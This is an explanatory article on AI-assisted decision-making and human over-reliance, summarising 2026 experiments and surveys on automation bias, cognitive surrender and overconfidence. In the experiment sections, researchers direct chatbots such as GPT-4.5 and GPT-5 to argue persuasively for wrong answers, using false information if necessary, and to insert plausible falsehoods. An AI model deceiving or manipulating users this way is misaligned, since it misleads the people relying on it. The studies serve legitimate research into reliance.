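# Decision quality when AI recommendations dominate: over-reliance, narrowed options and the loss of human challenge

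## What it means for AI output to dominate a decision

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an option, an answer or a forecast, and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. The recommendation may come from a statistical model that scores loan applicants, or from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which writes text in reply to a request. Researchers in psychology, computer science and management study this arrangement because people and AI systems often make different mistakes, so the two together could in principle decide better than either alone. In practice, the person can end up only approving what the system recommends.

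AI output dominates a decision when the decision-maker accepts the recommendation and would have accepted a different one just as readily. Suppose a manager approves an AI's proposal to open a branch in Poland, and would have approved Spain had the AI proposed it with equally fluent reasons. The manager has added nothing to the choice of country. The choice may still be good, but it is only as good as the recommendation, because no later step would stop a poor one.

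### Five steps in a decision

Suppose a company makes household water filters, sells them only in Germany and wants to grow. Its managers have to define the problem, list options, evaluate them, challenge the favourite and commit to a choice. An AI recommendation can come in at any of these steps, and its effects depend on which one.

Problem formulation means deciding what the problem is and what would count as a solution. When the founder asks a chatbot which country the company should enter next, the founder is assuming that growth means entering another country, though the company might do better selling to German hospitals. The chatbot may also introduce a criterion that nobody in the company chose, such as revenue after three years, and every later step will then be based on it, even though the owners care more about surviving a failed launch.

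The next part of the decision is the option set, the alternatives people consider before they choose. The chatbot lists Poland, the Netherlands, Austria, France and Spain. Turkey is missing and nobody brings it up, although the sales manager knows a distributor there who has twice asked for the product.

Most people picture AI being used to evaluate options. The chatbot scores each country on market size, tariffs and competitors, and ranks Poland top. A mistake here may be a factual error, such as an outdated tariff, or a poor choice of weights, such as giving market size a lot of weight and the cost of after-sales service hardly any. Someone who knows the trade can find either mistake if they can see the figures and weights.

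A challenge is any human act that tests the recommendation before the company adopts it, such as looking up the tariff, objecting to Poland or proposing Turkey. AI can help or hinder a challenge. Asking the chatbot to criticise its own ranking may reveal a weakness, but if the founder has it draft a reply to the sales manager's objection, the reply may end a discussion that the company needed to have.

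The company commits to the plan when the board signs it. By then, an AI may have written the board paper, proposing Poland and putting the other countries in an appendix. If the company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, the agent may send the first letters to Polish distributors as soon as someone clicks to approve the plan.

Choosing carefully from a shortlist cannot make up for the best option having been left off it. Suppose software cuts forty countries to five, with a 0.7 probability that the best country for the company is among them. The board's chance of picking the best country is 0.7 multiplied by its chance of recognising that country when it is on the shortlist. Even a board with perfect judgement would miss the best country three times in ten, and it could not detect the error by examining only the five.

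### Formal approval and real influence

That arithmetic underlies a complaint about human oversight of AI in business. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the company executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter who reviews an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer who studies a risk score and a procurement director who sees a ranked list of suppliers. Each has the authority to decide, but the software has already determined which candidates or suppliers get attention, which drop out and which ranks first. Bader argues that a signature shows who is accountable for a decision but not who shaped it. The approval on file looks the same whether the board weighed forty countries or looked briefly at one.

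Bader also argues that approval tends to become routine because the recommendation is clear, the deadline is near, and challenging the system takes extra work. Overriding the recommendation often requires a justification that accepting it does not. Bader therefore proposes that companies record what a system ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default, as well as who approved the result. The piece offers no measurements and is more an argument about incentives than a finding about firms.

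Many large companies plan to place their human check near the end of the process. In April and May 2026, the consultancy KPMG surveyed 204 leaders of US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion for its *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026). Of these, 52% said their main safeguard for AI agents over the following six to twelve months would be to have a person validate the outputs without overseeing each action or decision. That may be enough for an agent that only fills in forms, but if an agent gathers evidence, discards options and writes up a favourite, the person sees the work after the agent has made most of the choices.

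### Decision quality by outcome and by process

Whether any of this harms decisions depends on how we judge them, which can be by outcome or by process. By outcome, a decision is good if its results serve the aims of whoever made it, as when a company enters Poland and earns a profit. By process, a decision is good if, with the information they could have had at the time, people asked a sensible question, considered a reasonable range of options, weighed the evidence soundly and tested the favourite before committing. Because results also depend on luck, a good process can lead to a bad outcome, or the reverse. For example, a new tax may make a carefully planned entry into Poland unprofitable.

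A single result is therefore weak evidence about the process behind it. Suppose careful teams succeed in 70% of market entries and careless teams in 60%, and an observer thinks a given team is equally likely to be either. By Bayes' rule, one success raises the probability that the team was careful from 50% to only 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6), or about 54%. The observer may have to wait years for the company's next market entry to learn more.

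When an AI is reliable, good outcomes are even weaker evidence that people reviewed its recommendations carefully. If a system is right nine times in ten, a team that approves everything will have nine good results in ten, and its record will resemble that of a team that checked every case. Their results will differ only in the tenth case, or when conditions change and the system becomes less accurate. In the World Economic Forum piece, Bader predicts that companies that defer by habit will be efficient in familiar conditions and fragile when the market shifts. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a lack of checking does not show in the results until the AI makes a mistake that someone needed to catch.

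In some settings the outcome is still the better standard for judging decisions. A bank that makes thousands of small loans and learns within months who has defaulted can judge its methods by their results. If a laborious review leaves the default rate unchanged, it is wasted effort. Process matters most where decisions are rare, slow to show their results and hard to reverse, such as entering a foreign market.

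### How experiments measure reliance

To learn whether people handle a recommendation well, researchers need to know what those people would have decided without it. The judge-advisor experiment, which psychologists first used to study advice between people, provides that comparison. A participant, the judge, answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer as advice, and then keeps or changes the first answer. Since the researchers know the correct answer, they can record for each trial whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right.

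Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured how well people tell good AI advice from bad. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the advice with the final answer and leaves the first answer out. Ten others used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which bring the first answer in:

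- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the participant switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the participant kept the right answer.

In an invented example of why the first answer matters, a participant answers 100 yes-or-no questions alone and gets 60 right, while the AI gets 80 right.

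| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Questions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Both agreed and were right |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | Participant took right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Participant rejected wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance, caused by the advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance, but the error came first |

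The participant ends with 78 right answers, 18 more than alone and two fewer than the AI. Judged by accuracy, this looks like a modest success. Relative AI reliance is also respectable, at 24 out of 30, or 80%. Relative self-reliance is only 4 out of 10. When the participant was right and the AI contradicted them, they gave way six times out of ten. Someone who could always tell which of the two was right would have scored 90.

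The traditional count of over-reliance would be 16 out of the AI's 20 wrong answers. In ten of those 16 cases, the participant had already made the same mistake before seeing any advice, so the advice did not cause the error. Schemmer and colleagues object to the traditional measures because these measures cannot distinguish a person who judges the advice from someone who happens to agree with it.

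The design has limits that matter for office decisions. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first answer before showing the advice, while people at work often read the recommendation first and never form their own view. Writing down an answer may encourage independent thought, so the experiments may understate over-reliance at work. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or paid online workers, and seven simulated the AI. The experimenter also supplies the question and usually the possible answers. The measures therefore cover how people evaluate a recommendation and commit to it, but provide little evidence about who framed the problem or which options were left out.

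One common explanation for over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice and alerts instead of checking for oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in research on pilots using automated cockpit aids. They distinguished errors of commission, in which a pilot acts on a wrong alert, from errors of omission, in which a pilot overlooks a problem because no alert came. Accepting the outdated Polish tariff would be an error of commission, and failing to notice that Turkey was missing would be an error of omission.

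Automation bias is a tendency that can cause over-reliance, the event of accepting wrong advice, but over-reliance can have other causes too. A person may check the advice carefully and still accept it because they lack the knowledge to see the fault. By contrast, Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

### How common the situation is

Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend on what is asked and who answers. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of employers whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the official figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share that had done so rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey period that ended on October 4, 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*,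 Willison (2026) averaged six successive surveys and calculated a share of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees.

The reported level of AI use depends partly on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms about AI use "in producing goods or services". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the question now covers AI use in any business function. Willison notes that about 12% of the largest firms answered yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% answered yes to the new one by February 2026.

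Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of firms used AI. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the US figure as 78%. Yet the executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and Yotzov and colleagues found that a quarter did not use it at all. Ninety minutes a week is too little for AI to dominate most of an executive's decisions, though it is ample time to consult AI on a single question, such as where to expand. The figure also excludes the AI that staff use to prepare the papers an executive reads.

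None of these surveys counts decisions. The nearest official figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 117,000 responses to the Census survey from the winter of 2025–26. Of the firms that used AI, 45% used it for strategy and business development, which includes market entry. With adoption then at about 18%, that is roughly one US firm in twelve. Only around a tenth of the businesses in the sample responded, so the estimate is rough. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, reports a much higher figure. In its 2026 Global Human Capital Trends survey, 60% of executives said they regularly use AI to support their decisions.

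In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI at work, all at companies with at least 100 employees. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports that 32.8% of the 503 executives said they trust AI more than their own judgment, as did 34.8% of the 1,547 managers and 16.3% of the 2,952 individual contributors (employees who manage nobody). With groups of these sizes, chance could easily explain the two-point difference between executives and managers, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between either group and the individual contributors.

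Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, says the gap exists partly because leaders mostly need overviews and broad answers, which AI produces well, while other staff handle detailed problems that expose its faults. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that 81% of executives say they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers, but that executives are 3.3 times as likely as workers to use outputs they doubt. If both answers are accurate, some executives check the output, still doubt it and use it anyway.

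The survey measures stated trust, and Peck points out that it does not show whether executives follow AI advice when a decision is consequential. This distinction is standard in the experimental literature. Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and note that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Trusting AI over oneself is also not always a mistake, since AI gives the better answer on some questions. To show that these executives over-rely on AI, Charter would have needed to record how they responded to recommendations it knew were wrong.

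## How people come to accept wrong AI advice

Unlike Charter's survey, experiments let psychologists plant a wrong answer in the AI's advice and record who accepts it. Several teams published such experiments in 2026, many using short puzzles. In one well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the solver has to work out what the ball costs. The answer is five cents, but many people first think of ten cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

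### From a fluent answer to an adopted one

Suppose someone asks a chatbot this question before working it out, and it replies that the ball costs ten cents, with a neat one-line explanation. A friend who was unsure might have paused or hedged. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, note that people use such hesitations to judge how far to believe one another, and that AI output often lacks them.

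The answer also agrees with the person's own first thought. People tend to start reasoning carefully when they notice a conflict or feel unsure, and here they have little reason to do either. If the chatbot had said forty cents, they would probably have stopped to check. People are also less likely to say "I don't know" when an answer is already on the screen, as *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) documents.

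Checking an answer takes effort even when the answer is right. Checking the bat-and-ball answer takes a few seconds of algebra. Checking the Polish tariff in the water-filter company's market report could take the manager half an hour in a customs database, and the figure may well be right. So the person answering the bat-and-ball question types ten cents and moves on, and may later remember the answer as their own.

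Some people doubt an AI's answer and accept it anyway. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) logged what 77 people did during three realistic tasks with a chatbot that inserted plausible falsehoods into its replies. Those who caught few of the errors often copied and pasted text and did not read the task carefully at the start. They also tended to hesitate over a false statement and then accept it.

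### Offloading, surrender and automation bias

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the division of thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) add System 3, the reasoning an AI does outside the person's head. In their account, System 2 usually starts when a person senses conflict or uncertainty, and a confident answer from System 3 can settle the question before then.

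They distinguish two ways of using System 3. In cognitive offloading, people hand over part of a task but keep reasoning themselves, using the result as an input. A manager is offloading when she asks an AI to work out the import duty on a filter and then compares the countries herself. In cognitive surrender, people hand over the whole question, including the reasoning, as when the manager asks which country to enter and takes the reply as her decision. Nave's example of offloading, in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), is a calculator, which does the arithmetic while the user does the reasoning.

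Shaw and Nave argue that automation bias concerns specific errors, whereas surrender is a broader habit of depending on the AI. A person can also surrender to advice that is right, so the new term covers more than automation bias does. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students retained less mathematics when they used generative AI, but that calculators and search engines brought no such decline. A student who copies only correct answers makes no errors that a study of automation bias would count, but may still learn less.

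However, Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from people's answers rather than observing it directly. They looked at trials in which someone consulted the AI and received a wrong answer. If the person gave that answer, the trial counted as surrender (73.2% of cases). If the person rejected it and solved the puzzle, the trial counted as offloading (19.7%). In the other 7.1%, the person rejected the AI's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. By this rule, someone who worked hard at the puzzle but missed the AI's mistake counts as surrendering, while someone who read the AI's answer, ignored it and solved the puzzle alone counts as offloading. The 73.2% therefore measures over-reliance, and surrender is one possible explanation for it.

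### Three experiments with planted errors

Shaw and Nave's three experiments and a small online replication involved 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in total. Each participant answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions, like the bat-and-ball problem, have a tempting wrong answer. Participants with AI access could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a window beside the puzzle as often as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale.

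Study 1 took place in a university laboratory, with 121 people working alone and 238 who had access to the AI. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the AI was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Their average confidence was 77.0%, 11.7 points higher than that of people working alone, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

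The 79.8% overstates how much harm the wrong advice did, because the planted answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Shaw and Nave did not collect a first answer before showing the advice, so their figures allow only a rough estimate of the harm. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all the puzzles, but people consulted the AI on only 52.8% of them. If access made no difference when people didn't open the chat, accuracy fell by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points, on the puzzles where they did. That is still a large effect for an optional chat window. It means that out of every 80 times people followed wrong advice, they lost a right answer about 27 times and would probably have been wrong anyway the other 53.

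Study 2 tested time pressure on 485 people. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no limit. Everyone had access to the AI except on one randomly placed puzzle, which measured how well people did alone. Study 3 used the same design with 450 online participants, but tested incentives and feedback instead of a time limit. Some participants received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The table gives accuracy without AI for everyone, and accuracy with AI for those who consulted it on at least two puzzles.

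| Condition | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

In Study 2, time pressure hardly changed how often people followed wrong AI advice. Those who consulted the AI followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time under a 30-second limit and 74.6% without one. The limit mainly reduced their ability to replace a bad answer with a good one. In Shaw and Nave's classification, the share of cases in which someone rejected wrong advice and solved the puzzle fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%, and the share in which they rejected it but still failed rose to 13.8%. Part of this may come from unfinished answers, since the researchers counted running out of time as a mistake. Right advice was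 especially valuable under the limit, because frequent users who received it did far better than people who had to solve a puzzle alone.

Pay and feedback made people better at telling right advice from wrong. Those who consulted the AI overrode 42.3% of its wrong advice, up from 20.0%, and followed 92.2% of its right advice, up from 87.6%. If they had only become more suspicious of the AI, they would have rejected more of its right answers too. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong advice. Among everyone in this condition, including those who did not consult the AI, accuracy was 45.5% when the AI was wrong, well below the 64.2% they achieved alone. Shaw and Nave combined pay with feedback, so their experiment cannot show whether one or both caused the improvement.

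### Why feedback matters

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback alone and paid nobody for accuracy. In four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day ten. The answer is day nine, though day five is tempting. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, using false information if necessary.

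The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. For the fifth conversation in Experiment 3, they chose the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Every switch was therefore an acceptance of wrong advice, even when the assistant had been right four times before. The researchers also decided at random who would learn the correct answer after each conversation. These are the shares of participants who switched after a full conversation:

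| Assistant's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times out of four | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times out of four | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been consistently wrong persuaded 48% of people to abandon a correct answer, compared with 38% for one that had been consistently right. The two groups included only 97 people, so chance could easily explain the ten-point gap. Jones and colleagues therefore could not detect any effect of the assistant's track record when participants had no outside way of learning what it was.

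With feedback, people became much warier of the bad assistant. But those who had seen the good assistant succeed four times accepted its first mistake 67% of the time. Feedback therefore helps people recognise an assistant that is usually wrong, but it can fail to protect them from a reliable assistant's rare errors.

People who were unsure of their own answer were easier to persuade. In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth conversation was about a question on which the participant had little confidence, and the assistant argued for the right answer about half the time. Without feedback, 89% of participants switched to the assistant's answer when it had always been wrong before, and 90% did when it had always been right. With feedback, 95% switched when the assistant had always been right, and 61% still switched when it had always been wrong, even though participants in that group had just seen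 it fail four times in a row and rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

Participants without feedback still rejected some false answers. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. But rejecting one false answer did not make them warier of the assistant on the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

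Trust in AI also seems to start high. Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human participants who acted as advisers with the same instructions to persuade, and gave everyone feedback. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded participants who disagreed with it 83% of the time, while human advisers did so 50% of the time. GPT-5 remained persuasive if it kept being right and became less persuasive if it was right only half the time. A company therefore cannot count on new users to be cautious with an AI system until it has proved reliable.

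Jones and colleagues give several reasons why people seldom get such clear feedback outside the laboratory. People mostly consult AI about things they do not know, which makes it hard for them to notice an error. The result of following the advice may come late, depend on many other causes or never come. Strategic decisions tend to have all of these problems. If the water-filter company enters Poland and loses money, its managers may find out two years later, and the exchange rate or a poor distributor could be the cause as easily as the AI's advice. They will also never see how the company would have done in Turkey.

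A failed outcome is much weaker evidence of bad AI advice than a clear error is. Suppose a manager does not know whether an assistant is right 90% of the time or only 50%. Four clear errors in a row are 0.5⁴ / 0.1⁴, or 625, times as likely from the worse assistant, so the manager would soon know which one it was. Now suppose that sound advice leads to a successful launch 70% of the time and unsound advice 50% of the time. One failed launch is only 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.7, times as likely after unsound advice. By the time the launch fails, the manager may have accepted a dozen more of the assistant's recommendations.

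### A lower threshold for saying yes

AI advice can also change how much evidence people want before they agree to something, even if their accuracy stays the same. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, describes this with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person tells true cases from false ones. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the person requires before saying yes. Both come from the hit rate H, which is the share of true cases that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of false cases that do:

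d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of the normal curve. A positive c means the person leans towards no, and a negative c means they lean towards yes.

Suppose two managers each review 200 investment proposals, of which 100 are sound. The strict manager approves 70 sound proposals and 20 unsound ones, and the lenient manager approves 80 and 30. Both judge 150 proposals correctly, so a company that looked only at accuracy would rate them equally. They also have the same d′, about 1.37, but their criteria differ, at +0.16 for the strict manager and −0.16 for the lenient one. The lenient manager approves ten more sound proposals and ten more unsound ones, which leaves the company worse off if an unsound project loses more than a sound one earns.

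Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this sort in an experiment with 290 people in the UK. Participants saw 16 words, some of them chosen to mislead, and judged whether a given theme was present. One group worked without AI, and a second received a yes-or-no recommendation. A third received a recommendation with an explanation, and a fourth received one with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group had a "hypothesis-driven" design, in which the AI offered evidence and showed where it was uncertain but made no recommendation. GPT-4 had generated the advice beforehand, and the researchers arranged for 70% of it to be right.

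Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion, which reflects how much evidence people required, did. It was 1.16 in the group without AI. It was lower by 0.19 with only a recommendation, by 0.21 with a recommendation and the exploration tool, and by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation, even though explanations might be expected to make people more critical. In the hypothesis-driven group it was only 0.09 lower, a difference that chance could explain. That group took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who received only a recommendation.

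This shift need not be harmful, although Benk and Miller call it a "hidden bias". A criterion of 1.16 is very strict, and the groups that received recommendations were still strict, but less so. If missed themes and false alarms are equally harmful and equally common, a criterion closer to zero may be an improvement. The shift matters more where a wrong yes does more harm than a wrong no, as in approving an acquisition. Benk and Miller also report that participants who knew more about the task were better at telling true themes from false ones but were no less affected by the shift. All the participants were lay people judging word puzzles, so this result is weak evidence about experienced executives, even though Benk and Miller describe the more knowledgeable participants as experts.

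### Who relies more

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who said they trusted AI were the most likely to accept wrong advice. An increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer, rather than correcting it, by 4.4. People who enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were better at resisting wrong advice, as were those who scored higher on a short intelligence test. Jones and colleagues also found that people high in need for cognition were harder to persuade. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers but were no more resistant.

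Pearson and colleagues showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half computer-generated, and asked which were which. Beside each face was a prediction that supposedly came either from an AI or from other people. The researchers had written all the predictions, and half were wrong. Participants followed the supposed AI about as often as the supposed humans, on 48.4 and 46.9 of the 80 faces. Those with a more favourable view of AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones, but only if they believed the guidance came from an AI. If the same holds in companies, the executives in Charter's survey who trust AI more than their own judgment are the most likely to accept its mistakes.

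Participants in Pearson and colleagues' study agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions but only 17.3 of the 40 incorrect ones. The researchers take this as a sign that people used the guidance strategically, but people who ignored it would show much the same gap. In an earlier study without guidance, participants classified 67% of faces correctly. At that rate, they would agree with about 27 of the correct predictions and 13 of the incorrect ones without seeing them. The guidance seems to have added about four agreements in each case. This suggests that it swayed participants slightly in general, with little sign that they could tell when to resist it.

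The participants also judged their own reliance poorly. Those who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it, on average, on only 49.7 of the 80 faces. This is a reason for caution about surveys in which executives report how often they check or follow AI output.

### From puzzles to business decisions

In all of these experiments, the researchers controlled the advice, and it was wrong far more often than current AI models would be on such simple questions. The findings therefore show how people respond to wrong answers, but not how often GPT-4o or GPT-5 would produce them on their own. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but people might catch a smaller share of them. Someone who has seen an assistant succeed fifty times has less reason to check its next answer than a participant who has just seen it fail on half the puzzles.

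The stakes were also low. A wrong answer cost participants in Shaw and Nave's third study 20 cents and a lottery ticket, and most of the other participants lost nothing. Managers who could lose their jobs over a failed launch may check more carefully, as the effect of pay and feedback suggests. But a puzzle is unusually easy to check, since anyone can add up the prices of the bat and the ball. Managers can't use simple arithmetic to check whether Poland is a better market than Turkey, so even those motivated to check a recommendation may have no good way to do it.

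Many business decisions also depend on values and preferences, which advice may influence less than it influences beliefs about facts. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a charitable donation with real money after talking to an AI, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donation decisions did not differ between the three groups.

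## Why confidence rises when accuracy does not

In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who could consult an AI were 11.7 points more confident than people working alone, although the AI was wrong about half the time. Whether such a rise is a problem depends on what happens to accuracy at the same time. The calibration gap puts the two together:

calibration gap = average confidence − share of correct answers

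Someone who feels 80% sure of each of ten answers but gets only six right has a gap of +20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. Because the gap is an average, it can be zero for someone who is 70% sure of every answer and right 70% of the time, even though they are as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones.

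Managers' confidence affects which precautions they take before committing to a decision. Suppose the water-filter company could pay a consultant €20,000 to check the chatbot's case for Poland, and a wrong choice would cost €200,000. If the consultant would catch any mistake, the check is worth buying whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%. Managers who are 95% sure of Poland will skip it, because they expect to lose only €10,000 on average without it. If such recommendations are right only 70% of the time, the average loss is actually €60,000. Keeping cash in reserve or delaying the launch to run a trial in one city also looks wasteful to someone who feels sure.

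### Confident answers to questions few people could answer

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied confidence and accuracy using questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle a character called Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Online text seldom describes such details, so the model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, tended to invent them. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

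In Study 1a (314 people), those without AI declined 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live model failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b (310 people) the researchers showed recorded wrong answers instead. People declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

The 812 participants in Study 2 rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every question. Some also had a little money at stake.

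| Condition | Average confidence | Correct answers | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 29.6 | 27.6% | +2.0 |
| AI, no money at stake | 75.9 | 10.0% | +65.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 37.7 | 33.4% | +4.3 |
| AI, money at stake | 73.5 | 17.3% | +56.2 |

Confidence and correctness are both calculated over all six questions, including any the participant declined. It is unclear what a confidence rating means after "I don't know", and people with neither AI nor money at stake declined 17% of the questions. But if they rated their confidence on all of those at zero, leaving them out would only change the gap from 2.0 points to 2.4.

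People without AI knew few of the answers, and their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People with AI felt fairly sure but got even fewer right, so some must have accepted a wrong answer when they would have answered correctly alone.

The researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong, so the 66-point gap doesn't estimate how overconfident AI users are in general. If the model had been right every time, a confidence of 76 could have been too low. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but often answered the others correctly. The study found that having an answer available made people much more confident, even though the answer was wrong.

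### What money at stake changed

In Study 2, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. Those who had AI consulted it a little less often, on 4.93 of the six questions compared with 5.44 without the payments, and got more answers right. But they still declined only 2% of the questions, and their confidence hardly changed.

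Under these rules, answering pays on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. A participant who was 73.5% confident would expect to gain 4.7 cents per question, so answering was reasonable given what people believed. But the averages imply that people with AI lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 7 cents for people without it. Declining every question would have cost nothing. A penalty for wrong answers encourages people to say "I don't know" only if they feel unsure.

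Study 3, with 843 people, reminded participants of the payments at every question. It also dropped the confidence ratings, in case they had encouraged guessing. This time, money raised the share of questions participants declined from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but none of the three studies that tested this found a significant weakening.

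In Study 4, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared unrequested beside every question, as AI summaries now appear above search results. The share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1% without money at stake and from 39% to 7% with it, so advice can have this effect even when people don't seek it. Correct answers also fell, from 27% to 7% without money at stake and from 27% to 14% with it. Study 4 did not measure confidence, so it cannot show whether unrequested advice raises confidence as much as requested advice does.

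### Useful advice can widen the gap too

Confidence can rise faster than accuracy even when AI improves people's answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 1,161 people to ten yes-or-no questions each, which required reasoning from facts in an online knowledge base. Participants answered each question and estimated their chance of being right. A payment rule made honest estimates their best strategy. They could then revise both the answer and the estimate. Before revising, one group saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1 or Meta's Llama 3.1, another saw both the answer and the model's confidence, and a control group saw neither.

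| Group | Correct, before → after | Confidence, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 3.3 → 4.0 |
| AI answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 3.7 → 8.7 |
| AI answer and its confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6.1 → 14.6 |

Showing people the model's confidence made them surer but not significantly more accurate. The models' confidence was too high. On these questions, GPT-4o was right 68% of the time but gave an average confidence of 94%. In a larger set of 10,000 questions, the researchers' estimates imply that GPT-4o was right only about 54% of the time when its stated confidence was 90%.

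People whose initial confidence was below the median accounted for most of the change. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy by 8.6 points and widened the gap by 7.0 points. People who were already confident changed little on either measure.

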